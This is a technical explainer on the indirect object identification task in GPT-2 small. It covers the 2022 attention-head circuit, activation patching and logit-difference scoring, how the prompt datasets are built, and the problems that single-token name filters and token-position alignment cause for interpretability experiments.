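# Prompt templates, single-token names and position alignment in indirect object identification datasets

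## The task, the circuit and the patching experiment

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of finishing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with the right name, "Mary". A simple way to solve it is to find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 language models, does the task. Their explanation became a standard worked example in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts.

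Four positions in the sentence have labels. The indirect object, or IO ("Mary"), is the name the model should predict. The subject ("John") appears twice, first as S1 and then as S2. END is the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with slots for the names, a place and an object.

### Tokens and attention heads

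GPT-2 small works on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokens are whole words and some are fragments, and the token for a name in mid-sentence normally includes the space before it. The sentence above has 15 tokens, including a start-of-text marker that researchers often put in front. With the marker at index 0, S1 is at index 2, IO at 4, S2 at 10 and END at 14.

For each position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for the position, and 12 layers then add to it in turn. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by a small feed-forward network (MLP). The MLP processes each position separately. An attention head reads the streams at its own and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds a transformed mixture to the stream at its own position. Heads are therefore the only parts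 that carry information from one position to another. IOI requires this because "Mary" is at index 4 and the model makes its prediction at index 14.

*Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) gives head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) as a simple case. This head moves information about each token to the next token, so a head in layer 5 can get information about a pair of neighbouring words by attending to one position.

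### The logit difference

At END, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual measure of performance on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the subject name. TransformerLens, a software library that exposes a model's activations, has a tutorial notebook called *Exploratory Analysis Demo* that tests a sentence much like the one above. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. The corresponding probabilities are 70% and 4.5%.

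Suppose now that some head raises the score of every name by 2 because the context calls for a person. Both terms rise by 2, so the difference stays at 2.74. The difference is useful because IOI is only about which name comes next, not whether the next word should be a name at all instead of "the" or "them". The probability of "Mary" alone would mix the two questions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference for this reason. They add that probability can miss heads that work against the right answer, because it can barely fall once it is close to zero.

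A preference for one of the two names does not cancel. In GPT-2 small, the last normalisation step alone puts "John" ahead of "Mary" by about 1. The notebook therefore uses each sentence twice, with each name as the answer once. Among its eight prompts, the sentence about Dan and Sid scores 1.72 when the answer is "Dan" and 5.28 when it is "Sid". Part of that gap may come from the order of the names, because the repeated name comes second in one prompt and first in the other. The eight prompts average 3.55. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, with the IO name ahead of the subject in 99.3% of them.

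### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

A high logit difference shows that the model can do the task, but not which parts of the model do it. Activation patching is the main tool for finding those parts. An activation is any intermediate value in the computation, such as the output of one head at one position. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding value from a run on another prompt. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt paired with it here is "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to".

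| Index | Clean prompt | Role | Corrupted prompt | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | John | S1 | John | IO |
| 4 | Mary | IO | Mary | S1 |
| 10 | John | S2 | Mary | S2 |
| 14 | to | END | to | END |

Only one token has changed, but the two earlier names have traded roles. The experiment then runs as follows.

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. Over the notebook's eight prompts the average logit difference is 3.55.
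2. Run the corrupted prompt and take the same difference, still "Mary" minus "John". It is now −3.55, since the right answer has become "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer and index overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Rescale the resulting logit difference:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

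5. Repeat for every layer and index, which for the residual stream means 12 × 15 = 180 patched runs.

A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. A recovery of 0.5 can mean only that the model no longer prefers either name, since moving the difference from −3.55 to 0 gives 3.55 / 7.10, or 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch can produce this kind of false positive by merely damaging the model, because the damage also lowers the wrong answer's logit. They advise checking the two logits separately.

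In the notebook's sweep, patching has a substantial effect only at S2 in the early layers, and this effect moves to END at layers 7 and 8. Patching the other positions has essentially no effect. Part of this result is guaranteed because the two prompts differ only at S2 (index 10). Each position in GPT-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at indices 0 to 9 are identical in the two runs, and a patch there replaces a value with itself. S1 and IO must therefore score zero in this experiment, however heavily the model relies on them. A patch at index 10 before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it must score 1. The experiment's findings are the move to END and the layers at which it happens.

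Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can perform a function alone, corrupting one has little effect because the other still performs it, but restoring either one has an effect. If the function requires both heads, corrupting either one has an effect, but restoring only one has little. Path patching is a finer variant that changes the activation received by only one chosen later component, which separates a direct influence from one that passes through other heads.

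*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, still describes the basic method as using two prompts and three runs. It notes that researchers sweep over prompt pairs as well as layers and positions.

### Mean ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a partner prompt. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. They found that setting activations to zero instead gave noisy results, and later layers may depend on an activation's usual average value. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set.

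The reference set determines what the ablation removes. An average over the IOI sentences themselves (p_IOI) would still contain the information that a name repeats, which is a large part of the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over p_ABC, which uses the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeats. They also averaged separately for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

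A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers claim carries out the task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's score when everything else is ablated. The 2022 circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### The 2022 circuit

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. At S2, duplicate token heads attend back to S1 and register that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, also at S2, detect the repetition indirectly. Previous token heads copy information about S1 to the token after it (S1+1, the word "and" in the example), and the induction heads attend to that token. S-inhibition heads at END attend to S2 and pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared, which steers the name mover heads away from that name. The name movers, also at END, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the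 output. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The reason is unclear, but Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. Backup name movers contribute little until the regular name movers are knocked out, and then take over the copying. Knocking out all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
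|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies (IO, S1 or S2) |

This account is partial, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves the MLPs intact and unexplained, although knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model fail the task (the logit difference drops to −1.1). The circuit and the model can also behave differently when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal exposed this most, and found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

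### Why the dataset is part of the experiment

A successful patch finds components that handle the difference between two prompts. It misses components that treat both prompts alike, even important ones. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corrupted prompts that can be paired with the same clean IOI sentence, and each pairing traces something different.

| Names in the corrupted prompt (clean: John and Mary … John) | What patching can trace |
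|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the IO, and where it stands |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the IO, with its position held fixed |
| John and Mary … Alice | whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all components relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda found that this choice affects which heads patching detects. They patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, averaged the effects over 500 sentences, and counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the prompts by replacing S2 with the IO name, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced S1 and IO with random names and left S2 alone, they detected all three name movers and both negative ones, but none of the S-inhibition heads. A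 likely reason is that "Mary" no longer appears anywhere in the second kind of corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head can then at best direct attention to the right position, which now holds the wrong name.

Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the chosen token's vector, which avoids the search for partner prompts. On clean sentences, the name movers' attention to IO averaged 0.58. With noise at S2, it fell to 0.26, and their attention to S1 averaged 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads did not repair this pattern, although it did when a real name replaced S2. Zhang and Nanda recommend real replacement tokens wherever possible, and noise only when the tokens cannot be aligned or no similar token exists.

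Real replacements must have the same length as the originals, because a patch copies activations by index and not by role. If a two-token name replaces "John" at index 2 of the corrupted prompt, every later token shifts by one, which puts the comma at index 10 and S2 at index 11. The code would still copy the clean S2 activation into index 10 and return a recovery score, but that score would come from putting a name's activation where a comma's belongs.

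## How the original dataset is built and how later ones changed it

Wang and colleagues avoided such shifts by generating every prompt from a template and filling its slots only with single-token words. They call the resulting distribution p_IOI, list the templates in an appendix, and build each prompt in five steps.

1. Choose one of the 15 templates. Every template has two slots for the IO name, marked [A], and two for the subject's name, marked [B]. Thirteen of them also have slots for a place and an object.
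2. Choose an order. The appendix prints the templates in the BABA order, which names the subject first. Swapping the first [B] with the first [A] gives the ABBA order, which names the IO first.
3. Draw two names from a list of 100 English first names.
4. Draw a place and an object from a hand-made list of common words.
5. Remove the last [A]. That name is the answer, and the "to" before it is END.

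With "John" as [B], "Mary" as [A], "store" as the place and "drink" as the object, one template gives "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" in the BABA order and "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in the ABBA order. The answer is "Mary" in both orders.

### What the templates vary and what they keep

Here are four of the 15 templates, without the final name:

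- After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to
- Friends [B] and [A] found a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE]. [B] gave it to
- The [PLACE] [B] and [A] went to had a [OBJECT]. [B] gave it to
- Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument. Afterwards [B] said to

The templates differ mostly in their openings and verbs. Six open with "Then", two each with "After", "When" and "While", and one each with "Afterwards", "The" and "Friends". Nine use two sentences and six use one. The last clause most often reads "gave a [OBJECT] to", but can also be "wanted to give a [OBJECT] to" or "decided to give it to". The two templates about an argument have no object and end in "said to", so Wang and colleagues are not quite right when they write that the subject gives an object to the IO in all their examples.

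Several templates are near-duplicates. Three differ only in whether they open with "Then", "Afterwards" or "After the lunch". The two templates about an argument differ only in whether they join their halves with a full stop or with a comma and "and".

In every template, "and" joins the two names, the last clause repeats one of them as its subject, and the prompt ends with "to". No template includes a third person, repeats the IO name before the end, or puts the recipient before the object, as in "John gave Mary a drink".

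Because of this regularity, different rules give the same answer on every prompt. A model could output the name that occurs only once, the name that is not the subject of the last clause, or the name that differs from the most recent one. GPT-2 small's success rate of 99.3% is consistent with all three rules. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look inside the model or use sentences that these templates cannot produce.

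### Millions of prompts, thirty sentence forms

The number of distinct prompts follows from the steps above. There are 2 orders and 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways to assign two different names to the roles. The two argument templates have no other slots to fill, so:

prompts = 2 × 9,900 × (13 × places × objects + 2)

According to the appendix, the place and the object come from "a hand-made list of 20 common words", which could mean 20 words for each or 20 in total. The formula gives about 103 million prompts in the first case and about 26 million in the second, if the 20 words are split evenly between places and objects.

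The forum post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) provides a check. It describes running GPT-2 small on every BABA prompt that the original templates, names and words allow, about 9 million strings. The post gives two failure counts as both numbers and percentages, which put the total between 9.3 and 9.4 million. Dividing by the 9,900 pairs of names gives roughly 945 strings per pair, which corresponds to about 72 combinations of place and object. Eight places and nine objects would give exactly 72, so the two word lists probably contain about 20 words in total. The ABBA and BABA orders together then make about 19 million prompts.

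Almost all of that number comes from the names, which contribute a factor of 9,900, compared with about 72 for the places and objects, 15 for the templates and 2 for the orders. Doubling the list to 200 names would quadruple the number of prompts without adding any sentence forms. With two names, the generator would still produce all 30 sentence forms (15 templates in two orders), in about 3,800 prompts.

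The size of the dataset is therefore a poor guide to how widely a result holds. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers typically discover and analyse circuits with a narrowly defined prompt format, and p_IOI has such a format despite its millions of strings. A large sample also doesn't test each name pair well. The average logit difference of 3.56 comes from 100,000 sentences, about 0.5% of the possible prompts. If the draws were even, each sentence form appeared about 3,300 times, but each assignment of two names appeared only about 10 times. The average over forms is precise, but a pair of names on which the model regularly fails could easily go unnoticed.

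### p_ABC and the other name replacements

Wang and colleagues built p_ABC, their reference set for mean ablation, by drawing three unrelated names instead of two. The example becomes "After Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. The difference between BABA and ABBA also disappears, because swapping Alice and Bob just produces another p_ABC sentence.

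They also used p_ABC in path patching. They paired each IOI prompt with a copy in which three random names replaced the originals, and averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs.

This choice determines what the circuit has to explain. A head that detects only that a name should come next behaves the same on p_IOI and p_ABC, so it can be left out of the circuit while its average activation still contributes to the output. The 26-head circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not how it recognises that a name is needed.

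p_ABC also removes at once both kinds of information that the S-inhibition heads pass on, the token signal (which name repeats) and the position signal (where that name first stood). To change the signals separately, Wang and colleagues defined three replacements:

- Replace both names with random ones, using the same new name wherever an old one occurred. This makes the token signal irrelevant and keeps the position signal.
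- Swap the IO and S1. The same name still repeats, but its first occurrence is now where the other name was.
- Replace S2 with the IO name, which makes the other name the answer and inverts both signals.

Combinations of these replacements give six datasets, including the original. For a prompt about John and Mary they look like this:

| Names in the prompt | Token signal | Position signal |
|---|---|---|
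| John and Mary … John | original | original |
| Mary and John … John | original | inverted |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | random | original |
| Bob and Alice … Alice | random | inverted |
| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | original |
| John and Mary … Mary | inverted | inverted |

Wang and colleagues estimated how much each signal contributes by patching in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from each dataset in turn and measuring the logit difference. Most introductory material uses only the pairing in the last row. That pairing inverts both signals together, so when a patch restores the right answer, it is unclear which signal was responsible.

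### Datasets that reuse the design

Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues worked, published their code as *Easy Transformer*, with notebooks for several of the experiments. Others have since built prompt sets on the same design, some much larger and some tiny.

| Dataset | Templates | Orders | Names | Corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_IOI (Wang and colleagues) | 15 | both | 100, in either role | p_ABC and the replacements above |
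| mecha_ioi | the same 15 | both | probably 50 subjects and 50 IOs | none |
| TransformerLens notebook | 4, all with one construction | both | 8, in 4 fixed pairs | S2 replaced with the IO name |
| Study guide to ARENA | the notebook's 4 | both | the notebook's 8 | S2 replaced with the IO name |

In *Dataset Release*, Muhia (2022) published mecha_ioi, a ready-made collection of IOI sentences that uses all 15 templates in both orders. It is not affiliated with Redwood Research. His project page, *Learning Mechanistic Interpretability on Transformers with EasyTransformer*, lists one file of 26,010,000 sentences, another of 200,000, and an earlier set of 100,000. The earlier set is all in the ABBA order, mostly with words longer than one token. Anyone patching activations with the later files should still run each word through the tokenizer first.

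The sentences use different words from the originals. All the objects in the first hundred rows are fruit, and because the templates always put "a" before the object, some sentences are ungrammatical ("gave a orange to").

A less visible difference concerns the names. In the same hundred rows, no name appears both as a subject and as an IO. Martha, for example, is the subject six times and never the IO, while Deanna is the IO six times and never the subject. The size of the large file fits such a division exactly. With 50 subjects, 50 IOs, 2 orders, 20 places and 20 objects, the count is:

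50 × 50 × 2 × (13 × 20 × 20 + 2) = 26,010,000

If this reconstruction is right, the dataset has no pair of sentences in which the same two names swap roles, so a preference for certain names cannot cancel out of the average. If GPT-2 small gave higher scores to the 50 names that serve as IOs, its average logit difference would rise on every template, and a student could not identify the cause from the 26 million sentences. A student can use mecha_ioi to see how performance varies with wording, place and object, but comparing names requires generating the reversed sentences as well. Patching requires corrupted versions of the sentences, which the release does not supply.

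The eight prompts in the TransformerLens notebook come from four frames, each used twice, of the form "When (or After) two people went to a place, one of them gave something to". The fourth frame, about Martin and Amy in the park, is one of the original 15 templates with its slots filled, and the others differ from it by a word or two. The set can show where GPT-2 small carries information about the repeated name in this construction, but it gives no evidence about prompts with two sentences, a relative clause or a different verb.

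The prompts also keep each pair of names in a fixed order, with John, Tom, Dan and Martin always first. These names are the wrong answers in the four BABA prompts and the right answers in the four ABBA prompts. Averaging the notebook's individual scores gives a logit difference of 4.55 for BABA and 2.56 for ABBA. The model may score higher on BABA because that order is easier for it, or because it prefers the names Mary, James, Sid and Amy. Adding eight prompts with the opening names swapped, such as "When Mary and John went to the shops, John gave the bag to", would separate the two explanations.

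The notebook recommends trying several kinds of corrupted prompt, including one that changes only the order of the opening names. Pairing that prompt with the clean one isolates the position signal, but the usual recovery score does not work for this pair. "Mary" is the right answer in both prompts, so their logit differences may be close. The score divides by the gap between them, so a tiny change in the patched run could look like a large recovery. Wang and colleagues did not have this problem when they swapped the IO and S1, because they reported the logit difference itself after patching.

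**The ARENA exercises.** ARENA, a training course for technical AI safety work, includes exercises on IOI. A study guide to these exercises, arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, uses the same eight prompts as the notebook in its runnable code. Its corrupted prompts also change only S2. Learners must set up the model and the task, then patch the residual stream by layer and position and the attention heads one by one. Path patching and a full replication of the circuit are optional.

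The guide requires students to keep the prompts, model checkpoint and metric fixed while they compare results. Their report must name the site they patched and the prompts they used, and give one reason why the result might change in a broader experiment. The guide also warns that a result from one sentence may depend on its wording, token positions or names, and advises repeating an experiment across templates before naming a mechanism.

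The eight prompts are a weak test of whether a result holds across templates, because their four frames share one construction. A student who finds the same bright cells for John and Mary as for Tom and James has checked that the result holds when the names, place and object change. Testing it across templates would require prompts such as those about friends who find something or people who argue, in which the names and END fall at different token positions.

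## Choosing names that are one token long

A list of single-token names is valid only for a particular tokenizer, the program that splits a model's input text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary from strings that occur often in a large sample of text.

### How byte-pair encoding splits a name

Byte-pair encoding starts by splitting a sample of text into single bytes, one per letter, space or punctuation mark in English. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. GPT-2's developers ran 50,000 of these merges. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in order.

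A name becomes one token only if the tokenizer's merges produce the full string. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) gives an example where they stop early. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy", while BERT's keeps it whole. "ancy" probably has its own token because it ends common words such as "pregnancy" and "vacancy".

"Nancy" has no space in front of it in this example, which affects how GPT-2 splits it. Before merging anything, GPT-2's tokenizer attaches each space to the word that follows, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different strings with separate vocabulary entries, vectors and logits. Most names in ordinary text follow a space, so the form with the space is more frequent and more likely to be one token. The bare form occurs mainly at the start of a line or after a quotation mark. GPT-2 may therefore encode " Nancy" in mid-sentence differently from "Nancy". When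 scoring, a script that looks up "Mary" instead of " Mary" measures how likely the model is to write "toMary" rather than "to Mary".

Tokenizers merge frequent character sequences, so common names should usually be single tokens. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) checked this for 3,757 US first names and four models, including GPT-2. Wolfe and Caliskan counted how often each name appeared in copies or approximations of the models' training text. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it was a single token was as high as 0.835.

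### Why a two-token name causes trouble

The logit difference compares the scores of two tokens at END. If a name has two tokens, only the first has a meaningful score there.

If both names in a prompt begin with the token "N", the logit difference at END is the score of "N" minus itself, which is zero however well the model does the task. The recovery score is undefined because there is no gap between the clean and corrupted results. The logits that separate the two names come one token later, after "N". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes tokenizers that cause the same problem with numbers. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits, so the answers 91 and 97 both start with "9".

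A two-token name also shifts every later token by one index, so a patch would mix up their roles. Here are the opening tokens of "Mary and John went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and of the same prompt about Nancy, with the start-of-text marker at index 0:

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | and | John | went | … | John | gave |
| Nancy | N | ancy | and | John | … | , | John |

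Finally, the duplicate token and induction heads have to match S2 with S1, which is simple when each is a single token. If the name splits into "N" and "ancy" both times, the repetition covers two positions. The second "N" matches the first, but it would also match the start of any other word that begins with that token. The token after the first "N" is "ancy" instead of "and", so an induction head that attends there may only be helping to complete the name. It is also unclear which of the two S2 positions the S-inhibition heads would read.

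A single-token name can still have different tokens at S1 and S2. This happens when a prompt opens with the name, such as "Mary", because S1 then has no leading space but S2 does. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates all avoid this by putting at least one word before the first name.

### The filter and the MIB dataset

Filtering a list of names takes five steps:

1. Put a space in front of each name.
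2. Encode it without a start-of-text marker, which would add a token to every count.
3. Keep the name if the result is exactly one token.
4. Repeat with the tokenizer of every model in the study, and keep only the names that pass each time.
5. Encode some finished prompts and check that the names are at the expected positions.

The TransformerLens notebook converts each answer with `to_single_token`, a function that raises an error if the string is longer than one token.

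Mueller and colleagues used a filter of this kind for MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for locating circuits and variables inside language models. They put each name into the sentence "I am {name}", which supplies the space before the name, and checked that the name was a single token in all their models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They describe no such check for places and objects, and one of their places is "car dealership", so prompts from the same template can still differ in length.

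The IOI part of MIB contains 40,000 prompts, split evenly into training, validation, public test and private test sets. Mueller and colleagues built them from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Some of these came from the 2022 dataset and the rest came from ChatGPT, with a manual check. Each prompt has eight corrupted versions, including one that replaces S2 with a third name.

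The four sets share no templates, names, objects or places. If the division was roughly even, each has about 41 names and 11 templates, compared with 100 names in Wang and colleagues' list. Researchers never see the private test set. They upload a circuit or the location of a variable, and the benchmark scores it on prompts built from new material. This guards against circuits that work only for familiar words. But all four change at once, so a lower score on the private set could come from the new names or from the new templates. The private names also passed the same filter, so the set doesn't test longer names.

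Single-token names allow a simple comparison between two measures of accuracy. In greedy scoring, the IO must beat every other token in the vocabulary. In ranked-choice scoring, it only has to beat the other answer choices. Mueller and colleagues report both for the public test set:

| Model | Greedy | Ranked-choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 100% |
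| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 100% |

Llama-3.1 almost never ranks the subject above the IO, but on 31% of the prompts it ranks some other token above both. A low greedy score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model ranks the wrong name higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small in an audit that uses IOI partly because a single-token answer is easy to score. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% comes from comparing only the two names, so the audit probably used a stricter scoring rule, although its prompts may also have been harder.

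### Which names pass

The filter favours names that are common in the training text, and some groups have more of these names than others. An and Rudinger took 5,748 first names from US voter files, keeping those where more than half of the people with the name belonged to one ethnic group. White names and male names were more likely than others to be single tokens in GPT-2. Asian names were also relatively likely to be single tokens, probably because they are short, averaging 4.4 letters compared with about 6.4 for Hispanic names and 6.5 for Black names.

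For a later experiment, An and Rudinger collected up to 30 single-token names for each combination of gender and ethnicity. The table lists these counts alongside Wolfe and Caliskan's figures for how often the median name in each group occurs in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

| Group | Median occurrences | Single-token names in GPT-2 (at most 30) |
|---|---|---|
| White male | 13,593 | 30 |
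| Black male | 12,138 | 24 |
| Asian male | 4,172 | 23 |
| Hispanic male | 2,215 | 9 |
| White female | 2,142 | 30 |
| Asian female | 1,458 | 10 |
| Black female | 1,034 | 12 |
| Hispanic female | 679 | 8 |

The two columns use different lists of names, and the second gives counts rather than rates, so a group with more names in the voter files has more chances to reach 30. The counts may also understate how many names would work in IOI prompts. An and Rudinger show "Nancy" without a leading space, and if they encoded the whole list that way, they missed any name that is a single token only when a space precedes it. The imbalance is still large enough to affect a dataset, because a balanced list drawn from these names could have only eight per group, or 64 in total. With BERT's tokenizer, every group reached 30.

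This imbalance matters more for circuit research because there is some evidence that models process common and rare names differently. Wolfe and Caliskan inserted each name into the same 1,000 Reddit sentences and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors for rare names varied less from sentence to sentence, but differed more from the model's initial vectors for those names. The models apparently process rare names more while using less of the context. A circuit found with common names may therefore lack parts that the model uses for rare ones.

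An and Rudinger tested behaviour by putting names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recording which wrong answers the model gave for each name. In BERT, these error patterns separated single-token names from longer ones almost perfectly, even within the same gender and ethnic group. The effect was weaker in GPT-2. Longer names are also rarer, so frequency could explain part of the effect, and the task is very different from IOI. Still, the result is a reason to test longer names before assuming the 2022 circuit applies to them.

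Names that pass the single-token filter are still not interchangeable. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports failures on 1.348% of prompts built from the original single-token list, with Lisa as a notable case. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six local models choose between pairs of first names in a fill-in-the-blank task and found a preference for popular and white names.

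### Options for longer names

There appears to be no published circuit study of IOI with multi-token names. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which studies how fine-tuning changes the circuit, even describes the task as using single-token names. Researchers who want to use multi-token names can score and patch them in several ways, each with a drawback.

For scoring, suppose that name a consists of the tokens a₁ and a₂, and name b of b₁ and b₂. The model's preference for a over b is:

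log P(a) − log P(b) = [log P(a₁) − log P(b₁)] + [log P(a₂ | a₁) − log P(b₂ | b₁)]

A researcher can score the first token that differs between the two names. If a₁ and b₁ are different, the first bracket equals their logit difference at END, so the usual code still works. If they are the same, the researcher adds the shared token to the prompt and compares a₂ with b₂ at the new final position. This takes little extra work, but a piece such as "N" can also begin other names and ordinary words, and its score includes all of them. The comparison is especially unfair when one token is a whole name and the other is only a fragment. Adding the shared token also moves the prediction to a different position, where the model may use different heads.

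Summing the log-probabilities of a name's tokens gives the log-probability of the complete name. The tokens after the first need a separate run for each of the two names, so a sweep over 180 patches takes at least 360 runs. These later tokens also measure something other than IOI. If "Nancy" appeared earlier in the prompt, the model can produce "ancy" after "N" by copying, without identifying who receives the bag. The sum also puts longer names at a disadvantage, because each extra token can only lower it.

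Mueller and colleagues used a simpler rule for arithmetic problems with multi-token answers. They let the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer has and required an exact match. This works for measuring accuracy but is too coarse for most patching experiments, because a patch that greatly raises the correct name's probability scores zero if another word is still more probable.

A name of several tokens can be treated as one position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for prompts of different lengths. The method divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject. It estimates the effect of patching each connection between components at individual tokens, then adds up the effects within each pair of spans. For a two-token name that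 occurs twice, the connection from S1 to S2 combines four pairs of tokens.

Summing effects can hide important connections, because positive and negative effects cancel. Haklay and colleagues measured this on single-token IOI prompts in GPT-2 small by ranking connections twice, once by signed effects summed over all positions and once by absolute effects. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different samples. They did not measure cancellation between the tokens of a multi-token name, but it could occur there too.

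A span can also combine tokens that have different functions. Haklay and colleagues tested a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. People put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another, whereas a language model without extra guidance put all four in one. The circuits found with the single span were less faithful at small sizes but improved as they grew. With a two-token name, the model may identify the whole name only at the second token, and a single span would hide this.

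The method also requires the spans to follow the same order in every prompt. ABBA and BABA prompts would need separate analyses if the labels were "IO" and "S1". Labels such as "first name" and "second name" would allow a joint analysis but would mix the two roles. The method handles differences in length only between examples. Within a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, each activation still needs a counterpart at the same index, unless the researcher replaces the activation with an average.

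A first study could avoid most of these problems by using only two-token names with different first tokens. All prompts from a template would then have the same length if the places and objects also had fixed lengths, and the first-token logit difference would be usable despite its flaws. Patching the two S2 positions separately and then together would show whether the model detects the repetition at the name's first token or only at its second.

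## Aligning token positions between prompts

Two prompts of equal length can still be misaligned, with a name at some index in one and a comma at the same index in the other. Whether this spoils an experiment depends on how the experiment uses the activations. Activation patching copies activations between two prompts, so those two must match index by index. A heatmap averages patching results over a batch, so each index must have the same role in every prompt of the batch. Mean ablation averages activations over a reference set, so each index must also have the same role throughout that set.

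### Swapping the first two names

The first prompt in the TransformerLens notebook, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", has 15 tokens, counting the start-of-text marker at index 0. Swapping the first two names gives "When Mary and John went to the shops, John gave the bag to".

| Index | Original | Role | Swapped | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | John | S1 | Mary | IO |
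| 3 | and | S1+1 | and | |
| 4 | Mary | IO | John | S1 |
| 5 | went | | went | S1+1 |
| 10 | John | S2 | John | S2 |
| 14 | to | END | to | END |

The swapped prompt still has 15 tokens and differs from the original only at indices 2 and 4, so patching code will run on the pair. But S1 has moved from index 2 to index 4, which shortens its distance to S2 from 8 tokens to 6, and the token after it is now "went" instead of "and".

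This last change affects any experiment on the induction heads. The information about S1 that they use at S1+1 is at index 3 in the original prompt and index 5 in the swapped one. Copying the activation at index 3 from the original prompt to the same index in the swapped one would add a second source of information about John and leave the first in place at index 5. Replacing the information about S1 would require copying from index 3 to index 5, which puts an activation computed at "and" at the verb's position. Both experiments are legitimate, but they test different things, so a write-up should state which one it reports.

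### Averaging results over a batch

Each of the notebook's eight prompts lines up with its corrupted partner, but S1 is at index 2 in four of them and at index 4 in the other four. The heatmaps average over all eight prompts. Their labels come only from the first prompt, as stated in the notebook, so the column labeled "John" at index 2 covers S1 in half of the prompts and the IO in the other half.

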